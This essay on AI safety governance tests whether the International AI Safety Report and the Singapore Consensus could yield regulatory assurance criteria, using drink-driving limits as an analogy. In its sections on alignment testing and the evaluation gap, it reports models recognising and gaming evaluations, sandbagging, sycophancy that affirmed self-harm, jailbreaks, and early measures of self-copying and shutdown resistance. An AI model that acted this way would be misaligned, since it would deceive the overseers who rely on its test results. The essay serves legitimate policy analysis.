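# Scientific consensus assessments as a possible source of AI assurance criteria

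## What a regulator needs from a criterion, and what a scientific assessment provides

A scientific assessment is a review of existing research that appointed experts write for policymakers. The United Nations created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 to write such assessments about the climate, and other bodies review research on radiation and the causes of cancer. Since January 2025, groups of experts have also published assessments of the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Lawmakers have written some of the limits and categories from the older assessments into law. It is much less clear that they could draw on the AI assessments for criteria that a regulator would use to judge whether an AI system is safe enough.

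A developer wants to release a general-purpose AI system, meaning one that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks, and claims that the system is safe. The developer gives the regulator test scores and accounts of attempts to make the system misbehave. It may also provide a safety case, which the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe in a given operational context". The regulator has to decide whether this material is enough to support the claim.

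*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines assurance as the process of determining whether a system performs as intended. Assurance includes verification, which checks the system against a written specification, and validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. A chatbot specified to please its users could pass verification and still harm a user who needed to be contradicted.

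### The four parts of a criterion

An assurance criterion is a rule for judging a system. It has four parts: a defined property, a way to measure it, a threshold and a decision rule. The threshold is the measured value at which the judgement changes, for example from acceptable to unacceptable. The decision rule specifies what must happen when a system meets the threshold, misses it or cannot be measured.

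British drink-driving law has all four. The property is the concentration of alcohol in the driver's body. Police measure it with a breath test, which they may ask any driver they suspect of drinking to take, according to the Sentencing Council's *Drink driving*. The government's page *The drink drive limit* gives the threshold for England, Wales and Northern Ireland as 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, or 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood. Scotland's figures are 22 and 50. The decision rule is that a court can punish driving over the limit with six months in prison, an unlimited fine and a ban of at least a year. The government's *Drink-driving penalties* lists the same penalties for refusing to give a specimen. Otherwise, drivers who expected to fail the test would refuse it.

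If the law required drivers to be safe without defining "safe", one officer might check reaction times and another the brakes, and they could reach opposite verdicts on the same driver without either making a mistake. An AI regulator has a similar problem with the word "aligned". According to the glossary by Bengio and colleagues, it can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A developer who shows that a model follows the company's instructions has shown little about whether it is aligned in the other senses.

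If a drink-driving limit could not be measured, drivers and police would have to count drinks. The government warns that nobody can say how many drinks equal the limit, because weight, metabolism, recent meals and stress alter the result. Many AI tests are closer to counting drinks than to using a breathalyser, because they lack validity, which is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models trained to sound warm. The training made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

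Without a legal limit, people would argue over whether a breathalyser reading was too high. Several AI developers faced this problem in 2025, when they could not rule out that new models would help novices to develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. That may have been the right decision, but outsiders had no common threshold to check it against, because companies' safety frameworks differ in how they define thresholds and in what happens when a model crosses them. Casper and Mindermann still list practical thresholds for unacceptable risk as a topic that needs research.

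The decision rule has to exist before the result does. Otherwise the party under test can see the result and then choose the consequence. Casper and Mindermann note that some AI companies have revised their safety frameworks when a system crossed an earlier threshold, or when new regulations took effect. Some of those revisions may be well founded, but the party under test still should not be able to change the rule after seeing the result.

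A criterion can have all four parts and still be a poor one. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, discussed in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), required developers to report the results of adversarial testing for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The property, the measurement, the number and the consequence were all clear. But researchers dispute whether training computation tracks danger. Some defend the measure, some reject it as a poor proxy, and others would use it only alongside measures closer to the risk. Blood alcohol is also a proxy, for impairment, but crash studies connect it to deaths. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI developers mostly set thresholds on capabilities, and that this often neglects outside factors such as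 who might want to misuse a model.

### From evidence to a criterion

Discussions of "what the science says" often run together several different activities. Bommasani separates three of them:

- **Producing evidence** means running the studies, tests and experiments.
- **Synthesising evidence** means collecting and weighing what those studies found, including where experts disagree.
- **Forming consensus** means taking experts through a procedure by which they reach and record a shared judgement that did not exist before.

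Setting criteria is a necessary fourth activity, in which someone with the authority to do so specifies the property, the measurement, the threshold and the consequence.

A synthesis can be complete when it reports a disagreement, but consensus formation has to work on the disagreement through repeated discussion and record any dissent that remains. The two are easily confused because a synthesis can also report an existing consensus. Writing before the United Nations formed its own AI panel, Bommasani regarded the International AI Safety Report as the best available synthesis, found no established process for forming consensus on AI policy, and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, start one. Overlapping syntheses can still be useful, but rival consensus processes tend to split the collective view they are meant to create.

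Drink driving shows how setting a criterion differs from producing and synthesising evidence. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, an official body that reviews medical and public-health evidence, synthesised researchers' studies of alcohol and crashes for a government inquiry. It found strong evidence that any amount of alcohol affects a person's ability to drive. The Department for Transport's *Proposed changes to penalities for motoring offences* (2026), a consultation paper, gives the institute's risk estimates. The table below shows them alongside the current limits.

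| Alcohol per 100 ml of blood | Risk of dying in a crash, compared with a driver who has no alcohol in the blood | Where drivers may legally drive at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50 mg | At least 3 times | Throughout the UK |
| 50 to 80 mg | At least 6 times | England, Wales and Northern Ireland |
| 80 to 100 mg | 11 times | Nowhere in the UK |

Scotland and England have different drink-driving limits, although they have the same evidence. Northern Ireland plans to move to 50 milligrams, with a limit of 20 for novice and professional drivers. Researchers can estimate the relative risk of a crash at each blood-alcohol level, but legislators must decide the highest risk the law will tolerate and set the limit at the level that produces it. More crash data can make the estimates more precise, but can't determine how much risk to tolerate. A sudden jump in risk would at least suggest where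 to set the limit, but the institute found a steady exponential rise.

Some of the British argument is about facts. The Department for Transport estimates that a lower limit would save between 25 and 100 lives a year, but Scotland saw no significant fall in casualties after its own cut in 2014. A study there also found no loss of custom for the drinks trade. By contrast, Irving (2026) argues in the pub-trade article *Drink-drive limit cut is not the answer to safer roads* that a cut would hurt rural pubs and that tougher enforcement would do more for safety. Alcohol Change UK's *Consultation response* uses the threefold risk figure to argue for a limit of 20 milligrams for everyone. Better studies could narrow these disagreements, but they could not settle how many deaths would justify restricting what drivers may do. The department offered no preferred option when it opened the consultation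 in January 2026, and ministers were still preparing their reply on 26 November, according to Road Safety GB's *RAC urges Government to introduce alcolocks for repeat drink-drive offenders*.

Other industries have written down how much risk is tolerable. In American aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances of this kind about AI systems. Even if they could, someone would still have to decide how much risk is tolerable.

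The aviation figure is consistent with this division of labour, even though it came out of an expert process. Experts can propose such a number, and they may be the best people to draft it, but in doing so they make a judgement about other people's exposure to harm. A regulator who adopts the number needs some authority for that judgement beyond the experts' knowledge of engineering. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, likewise argues that engineers cannot set the acceptable failure rate, δ, alone, and that companies should not set it by certifying themselves. It adds a difficulty peculiar to AI. Uses such as emergency response and acute clinical triage have no accident record from which to derive a rate and no existing social agreement about one, so the process that sets δ would also have to create that agreement.

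A regulator could try to avoid the choice by requiring only that a new system be no more dangerous than what already exists. European transport regulation has a principle of this kind, and many AI developers now assess "marginal risk", the difference a model makes against some baseline. But this sets r* at the present level of risk and assumes that level is acceptable. It also depends on a fixed baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare new models with human performance, their own previous models or competitors' models. If each release may be slightly riskier than the last, every release can pass while the total risk keeps growing.

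### Why goals are harder to check than abilities

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do (its capabilities) or what it tends to do (its propensities). Alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour and goals match what its developers or users intend. It therefore concerns propensities, which are harder to establish than capabilities.

An evaluator needs only one successful break-in to show that a model can break into a computer network, but showing that a model is aligned would require knowing how it behaves in every situation it will meet, and nobody can test them all. Casper and Mindermann explain that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model might do. They cite OpenAI's April 2025 tests of GPT-4o, which failed to detect that the model was so flattering that it affirmed some users in unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Claims that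 a model lacks an ability are similarly hard to establish, since a failed attempt may only mean that the tester prompted the model badly.

A further problem is that the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same location. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. An observer could not have determined from the agent's training record whether it had learned to seek the coin or the location.

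Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes this worse because it can change how the model behaves in the test. Police don't have this problem with breathalysers, since recognising the test doesn't change a driver's blood alcohol. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 per cent and 11 per cent.

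*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. Good conduct in a test may therefore partly reflect the model's awareness of being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless under evaluation and act differently once in use. It argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings, and that without this access governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system.

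When Apollo tested Claude 4.6, the model's output so often mentioned that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of the model's alignment. For a regulator, that is neither a pass nor a fail. Drink-driving law penalises drivers who refuse to give a specimen, and a criterion for alignment would need its own rule for tests that give no usable result.

Three international efforts now bring experts together on the science of AI safety: the International AI Safety Report, which synthesises research on capabilities and risks; the Singapore Consensus, which sets research priorities; and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. For each, we should ask which of the four parts of a criterion it supplies.

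## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, the oldest of the three efforts, dates back to November 2023, when the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the attending governments called for a common account of the evidence. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the work, according to the government's official notice on the project, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Two shorter Key Updates followed in October and November 2025 because AI capabilities had kept changing quickly since the first report, as Bengio explained in an International AI Safety Report release. The second full report came out on 3 February 2026.

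The 2026 edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's think-tank briefing *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio and colleagues say more than 100 experts were involved, of whom about 30 wrote the text and the others advised or reviewed. This edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered.

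Governments take part by nominating members of an Expert Advisory Panel. For the first report, 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations did so, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still counted 30 countries, plus the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The 2026 edition lists the same three organisations but only 29 countries, because the United States had dropped out. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from international commitments, as the US did elsewhere that winter.

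American researchers still helped to write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it. The loss of the US government's backing matters more for what happens to the report after publication. Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States, so the government with the most developers in its jurisdiction no longer backs the assessment.

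### From nomination to final wording

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the principles and procedures for the work. Together with the account of the review process in the 2026 edition, it gives this sequence:

1. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one member of the advisory panel. The UN also nominates one, and the EU and the OECD now do the same.
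2. The chair appoints the writers and a separate group of senior advisers.
3. Outside specialists review early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil-society groups then review a consolidated draft.
4. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The panel must meet at least twice for each report.
5. If panel members still disagree after meeting, the chair decides the substance.
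6. The panel sees a near-final version. Members who still disagree can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording their view.

The chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The 2026 edition describes this a little differently, saying that the writing team had joint discretion over the content under the chair's leadership. The British government wrote the procedures for the interim and first full reports, and intended to review them before any later one. The change log up to July 2025 mentions only a new list of panel members, so the 2024 text may still apply.

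The UK government said that bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the principles. However, the AI report does not follow that panel's practice of having governments approve a summary line by line. Governments therefore cannot remove sentences from the report, and its writers can publish quickly. They produced two updates and a full report in under four months. The drawback is that governments have not agreed to the text. A disclaimer in the 2026 edition warns that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. A regulator who relied on one of the report's findings could not tell a developer that their government had already accepted it.

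The rules on evidence are loose because the field moves too fast for the writers to wait for peer review. The principles allow sources that have not been peer reviewed if they are of high quality, but do not define "high quality". Writers must acknowledge the limits of what they cite. Some of the evidence comes from the companies under assessment. For example, a chart in the 2026 edition that shows attacks on AI models succeeding less often over time uses success rates that developers reported for their own models.

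Under the principles, the writers are also asked to state where experts agree and to explain where and why they don't. The principles don't provide for a survey or vote to establish how many experts agree. The panel tries to reach consensus on the text of the report, and the chair can end that attempt. The report is therefore a synthesis in Bommasani's sense, even though its authors find "a high degree of convergence" among contributors on its core findings.

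### The evaluation gap

The 2026 edition's most important finding for a regulator is that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap".

Part of the gap comes from the tests themselves. Many use multiple-choice questions, which models can often answer using shortcuts. Others have leaked into the training data, so a high score may reflect memorization, and most developers neither track nor disclose this. Even a sound test can mislead if real conditions are messier. In one study, an AI agent wrote working code, but its documentation, formatting and quality needed significant human work before a real project could use it. In another, which examined more than 300,000 real interactions, medical models with strong test scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Testers also cannot anticipate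 everything users will try. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

In all these cases the test makes the system look better than it is, but tests can also understate a system's abilities. In experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions, a behavior evaluators call sandbagging. If tests always erred in the same direction, a regulator could allow for the error with a safety margin. But the regulator does not know which way to adjust, because a high score on a test about viruses may exaggerate the help a novice would get in a real laboratory, while a low score may come from sandbagging.

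The gap is therefore in measurement, the second part of a criterion. A legislature could set any threshold for a test score and still not know how much danger that score represented.

### Safeguards and risk management

Even if nobody can be sure what a model will do, developers can try to limit the damage. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict what an AI agent can access. The International AI Safety Report describes real progress on these safeguards, but also many attacks against them. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 attacks that made leading models violate their own companies' policies. Developers train their models to resist known attacks, and attackers then look for new ones.

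Removing harmful examples from a model's training data can be ten times as effective as adding defences later at stopping someone from retraining the model for harm, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. Protection against retraining matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and which their developers cannot recall. The 2026 edition put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

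Because every safeguard has weaknesses, developers use several together, an approach known as defence in depth. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose three filters each stop nine attacks in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets through all three, but if the same attacks get past every filter, one in ten does. A regulator would need to know which case applies and couldn't tell from the number of layers alone.

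At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle the risks of more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and more than two dozen have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Evidence that these measures work is scarce. Bengio and colleagues note that there are no standardised outside audits of whether companies follow their frameworks, and that a study found companies kept some earlier voluntary commitments and neglected others. They also note that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

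### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report aims to help policymakers with what it calls the evidence dilemma. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, but researchers need longer than that to establish how the systems affect people and institutions, and major legislation usually takes years. A government that acts early must rely on thin evidence and may entrench a rule that doesn't work or does harm. Waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime, and some of that evidence may be the harm the government wanted to prevent.

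Thresholds for training computation show how an early rule can become outdated. They are based on the assumption that developers make models more capable mainly by using more computation in training. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's answers by letting it use more computation each time it responds, which a training threshold does not count. The threshold would therefore be a worse guide to what a model can do than it was when the rule was written.

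An annual assessment also becomes outdated between editions. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, which means it more than triples in a year. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so by the end of 2026 its account of agents will describe much weaker systems than the ones a regulator has to judge.

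Waiting would not necessarily produce the missing evidence, because developers hold much of it. They keep private much of what they know about the data they used, the problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests, sometimes for legitimate commercial or security reasons. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing at about 3.5 times a year, the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. A law that makes developers disclose test results or report incidents therefore eases the dilemma before anyone settles how dangerous AI is. China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce such measures.

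Another way to ease it is an if-then commitment, in which a developer or government decides in advance what will happen if a model turns out to have a given dangerous ability. No one has to predict when the ability will arrive, but someone still has to be able to tell when it has, so the evaluation gap remains a problem.

The UN's AI panel described the same dilemma in its preliminary report of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This corroboration is weaker than it looks because Bengio co-chairs that panel. The Singapore Consensus also shares contributors with the 2026 International AI Safety Report, including Casper, who belonged to the report's writing group, and Mindermann, who was its scientific adviser.

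### What the ban on recommendations excludes

The dilemma involves two kinds of mistake. The International AI Safety Report does not say which is worse, and its rules would not allow it to. The 2024 principles require reports to be neutral on policy issues and prohibit policy recommendations. The 2026 edition repeats these requirements and adds that the advisory panel gave only technical feedback.

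Bengio and colleagues explain in their conclusion that policymakers in different places can then act on their own communities' values while sharing a scientific foundation. They also expect acceptable levels of risk to vary with countries' institutions, cultures and politics. There is probably a practical reason too. The panel has included nominees from China, the European Union, Saudi Arabia and, until 2026, the United States. It is hard to imagine them agreeing on how strictly to regulate AI companies, and the chair, who can settle disputes about evidence, has no comparable authority over that question.

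The rule against recommending policy clearly excludes only two of the four parts of a criterion: a recommended threshold for acceptable risk, and advice on what a regulator should do when a system crosses it. The writers could still define a dangerous ability precisely, or report that one test measures it better than another. They could also say which test would be accurate enough for a government that had already chosen a threshold. Where the 2026 edition doesn't do these things, the main reason is the state of the science.

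It is also hard in practice to assess the evidence without making recommendations. The International AI Safety Report concludes that current techniques for managing risk are "improving but insufficient". A technique can only be insufficient for some purpose, so this judgement assumes a standard of safety that the report does not specify. Readers have also taken the report as a call for action. The summary on Lewis Silkin's website describes the first edition as calling for "urgent and adaptable action by policymakers".

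### Testing a threshold from the report

The 2026 edition comes closest to a criterion in its discussion of safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues illustrate if-then commitments with a model found to have "the ability to meaningfully assist novices in creating and deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In this example, the developer must then introduce stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

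The property is reasonably clear. It concerns help to novices, so a model that only speeds up experts' work would not meet the condition. A regulator would still have to decide who counts as a novice, and whether the condition covers a model that helps create a weapon but not deploy it.

The example does not specify how to measure whether the model has the ability. This omission matters because testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon and must use substitutes, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks. The evaluation gap casts doubt on how well results from these substitutes reflect the model's real-world ability.

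The example says "meaningfully" instead of setting a threshold. The word could mean that a novice's chance of success doubles, or that it rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The example also does not specify the baseline, which could be a novice with a search engine or one with last year's model.

The decision rule is the strongest part because it states the consequence in advance. However, "stronger" security is vague, and the developer both makes the finding and carries out the response. The rule also does not cover inconclusive results. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 treated an inconclusive result as a positive one, a sensible rule that a regulator could adopt.

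Real frameworks are more detailed than this illustration. The 2026 edition summarises the frameworks of a dozen developers as they stood in late 2025, and four are shown here.

| Developer | Condition | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | Halts further development until safeguards and security meet a stricter standard |
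| Amazon | The model's capabilities could cause significant harm to the public if misused | Withholds public release until it has appropriate safeguards |
| xAI | The model reaches set scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities | Applies heightened safeguards in high-risk scenarios, such as terrorism |
| Magic | The model crosses numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks | Tests for dangerous capabilities and adds protections, or halts development |

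OpenAI and Amazon describe the harm a regulator would want to prevent, but their conditions contain no value an outsider could check. The benchmark scores that xAI and Magic use are easier to check, but it is uncertain how closely they track the harm. Bengio and colleagues do not report a connection between benchmark scores and attacks comparable to the one crash studies found between blood alcohol and crashes. They also observe that safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative thresholds for risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

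The report could therefore give a regulator a list of properties worth testing for, a good account of how tests fail, and some examples of decision rules. The regulator would have to get the threshold, and a test good enough to support it, from elsewhere.

### Use by governments

There is little record of governments using the report. Panel members are expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list. Australia has done this through its government's page *International AI safety report 2026*, which presents the findings to an Australian audience, names the country's panel member and repeats that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Similar pages cover the first report and the first Key Update.

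Other statements describe how the report was meant to be used. When the second edition appeared, the International AI Safety Report (2026) said that its findings would inform discussions at that month's AI Impact Summit in India. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlighted evaluations, dangerous-capability thresholds and if-then commitments as practical approaches, and wrote that the report should help shape national strategies. Ministers may well have used it without leaving a public record, but circulating a report and discussing it at a summit are very different from using it to decide whether a company may release a model.

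A regulator that wanted to incorporate the report into a licensing procedure would also have to consider whether it will continue to be published. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries settle on a suitable long-term international home.

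## The Singapore Consensus on research priorities, 2025 and 2026

The Singapore Consensus recommends what scientists should study, whereas the International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend policies. Work on the Consensus began on 26 April 2025, when the Singapore government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss AI safety research. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write the document, told Euronews (2025) that the governments' AI summit in Paris that February had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), published twelve days after the Singapore meeting, sets out the areas of research on which the participants broadly agreed.

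A second meeting followed in May 2026, and an updated report came out that July. The organisers wanted to take account of more capable models, wider use of AI agents and growing misuse, including AI-generated sexual content, scams and cyber-attacks, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. IMDA, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is a Singapore government agency that helped to run the secretariat.

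| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April | 18 and 19 May |
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members |
| Major AI companies with staff among the contributors | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Alibaba, Ant Group, Anthropic, ByteDance, Google DeepMind, Huawei, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chinese research institutions | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Fudan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University |
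| Government AI institutes and offices | EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK | EU, Japan, South Korea, UK |

The main change is that the 2026 list of contributors includes people from China's large technology companies, which had nobody on the 2025 list. This matters because standards meant to apply in both China and the United States will need support from developers in both. Neither list includes anyone from a US federal agency, although American companies and universities are well represented. Contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI researcher's name on the list does not commit OpenAI to anything.

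All eight members of the 2025 committee were academics. The 2026 committee included an IMDA official and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. The host government and the industry therefore both contributed to the 2026 text. Their involvement matters less for a research agenda than it would for a safety limit.

### Three areas of research, then four

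Song and colleagues divided the field into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying the result. Control covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when it misbehaves.

The boundary between development and control depends on what counts as part of the system. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if it is part of the system, and to control if it is a separate safeguard. A regulator would have to decide which applies before testing, because the same model might pass with the filter and fail without it.

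The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which the 2025 edition covered in a single paragraph of its control area. Casper and Mindermann explain that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The new area includes faster repair of vulnerable software, screening of commercial DNA orders, and shared reporting of serious incidents. This research concerns how well a society copes with AI, so it cannot directly supply a criterion for judging a system, but it could supply data for one. Incident reports might eventually let researchers connect a test score with harm, as crash records let them connect blood alcohol with deaths.

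Societal resilience also includes tracking the models that developers use internally. Developers use their most capable models this way before release, without outside oversight, and increasingly rely on them to build and check other models. A rule that applied only at release would not cover this use, so Casper and Mindermann want research into secure ways for outside authorities to learn about internal uses that cross regulatory thresholds.

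Both editions leave out research on AI policy, and the second describes itself as "not a policy document". It does include a note for officials that sorts the research by policy area, and it has a companion report on managing AI agents.

### How the participants reached agreement

In 2025 the committee prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British and American governments. It sent the draft to everyone attending, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments. The 2026 process was similar but started from the 2025 text.

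Neither edition reports a vote or a rule for handling conflicting comments, and neither names anyone who disagreed. Members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel can at least ask for a footnote recording their disagreement. In the 2026 conclusion, Casper and Mindermann acknowledge only in general terms that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research, which is a large exception for a document about priorities.

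By Bommasani's definitions, this process is more than synthesis because experts discussed and revised a shared text, but less than consensus formation because it did not properly record dissent.

Agreement was probably easier to reach because the participants did not have to agree on much. The organisers sought research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable", according to the Singapore Conference on AI's web page about the project, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Someone who thinks people will soon lose control of AI and someone who finds the idea implausible can both support research into whether it could happen. Song and colleagues cite this disagreement as a reason to do the research. They quote the first International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts considered loss of control within several years implausible while others considered it likely,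 and conclude that the field needs better methods for assessing the risk.

Companies also lose little by sharing this kind of research. Song and colleagues compare it to the way Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. A limit on dangerous capabilities would be harder to agree on, since it could keep a company's product off the market.

Agreement on research priorities is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the facts, and even weaker evidence of agreement on how much risk to accept. The two editions also make factual claims, some of them alarming. Casper and Mindermann warn that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". More than 100 people had the chance to object to that sentence, which is some evidence that they agreed with it, but a reader cannot tell whether nearly all of them believed it or only about half.

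### Measurement and outside audits

The 2025 edition has a section on metrology, the science of measurement. Song and colleagues find that current methods of assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They distinguish three kinds of validity that tests often lack:

- **Internal validity** means that the test measures a real ability and not some quirk of the test.
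- **External validity** means that the result also holds when people use the system.
- **Construct validity** means that the test captures the abstract concept it is supposed to measure, such as deception.

The Singapore Consensus cites research in which different tests of AI systems' values gave very different results because of simple choices in experimental design. A regulator who relied on one of those tests would partly be judging the experimenter's choices.

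Better measurement would also allow smaller safety margins. If testers can estimate a dangerous ability only to within a factor of five, a cautious regulator would have to set the limit at a fifth of the level it feared, and would then reject some harmless models.

Song and colleagues call for audit research on technical "red lines" or risk thresholds, test procedures that different organisations can share, and ways to use audit results in decisions. These correspond to the threshold, the measurement and the decision rule, which are three of the four parts of a criterion. All three were still research topics in 2025.

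The 2026 edition has no section on metrology, but it lists what an evaluation report should document: the version of the system, the environment and task, how testers tried to draw out its abilities, what counted as success, and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to a risk. A regulator could require these details now, even without agreement on how dangerous a model is. They would make results easier to compare and repeat, though the regulator would still have to decide which results were good enough.

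The firmest claim of agreement is about access for outside evaluators. Casper and Mindermann report a "solidified academic consensus" that evaluators can scrutinise a model better when they have deeper access to it and to the company behind it, and that secure facilities can help provide this. Ideally the arrangement would be double-blind. Evaluators would have no direct access to the model's parameters, to prevent theft, and the developer would not see exactly which tests they ran, so it could not prepare the model for them.

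Researchers know that secure methods are possible, but companies have been slow to adopt them. It is also unclear how much access each kind of test requires and how the results should affect decisions about risk. Full access would improve the measurement, but the evaluator would still have to decide what to accept.

### Thresholds and red lines

Both editions describe risk thresholds as points at which a risk requires action. Both give the example of a system that can "substantially assist malicious users in conducting cyberattacks", which "may be considered an unacceptable risk", but neither defines "substantially".

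Thresholds are more prominent in the second edition. Casper and Mindermann list agreed risk thresholds first among the research directions that matter in every policy area. For biological and chemical weapons, they want practical thresholds alongside uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. An uplift study can produce the measurement to which a threshold applies. If a study found, for example, that a model doubled the share of novices who complete a laboratory procedure, someone would still have to decide whether doubling is too much, and neither edition proposes a figure.

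For loss of control, the 2026 summary for policymakers calls for "clear, operationalizable red lines", meaning limits precise enough for a tester to apply. The section it refers to sets no such limits, but describes what researchers have begun to measure, such as whether models can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software built around them. Casper and Mindermann caution that these results are early evidence about particular abilities and do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. The results also depend on the model, the task and the budget. Whoever draws a red line will have to decide which abilities are unacceptable and under which conditions.

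A regulator would also need to know that a system was on the right side of the line. The 2026 edition covers three ways of verifying this, none of which is yet strong enough:

- **Red-teaming**, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, finds real weaknesses but sometimes misses them.
- **Quantitative verification** would put a mathematical bound on the chance of a given behaviour, as engineers do for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It cannot yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.
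- **Interpretability research** examines how a model works internally. Some developers already use it to supplement their tests, but its practical advantage over simpler methods is unclear.

If a regulator wants to judge alignment, even the property to be assessed is unsettled. According to both editions, researchers do not know what coherent goals or values current systems have, if any, so in practice they work on whether a system behaves as intended. That is easier to test, but people disagree about how AI should behave. Casper and Mindermann call this disagreement "fundamentally unsolvable" and suggest handling it with accepted procedures, such as voting. Scientists could help design such a procedure, but they would have no special claim to decide the outcome.

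The main exception is child safety and image-based abuse, the only one of the 2026 edition's seven policy areas where Casper and Mindermann describe the science as "comparatively mature". This area mainly lacks standardisation, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. The threshold for sexual abuse images of children is also unusually simple. Most countries already prohibit them, so nobody has to work out how many to tolerate.

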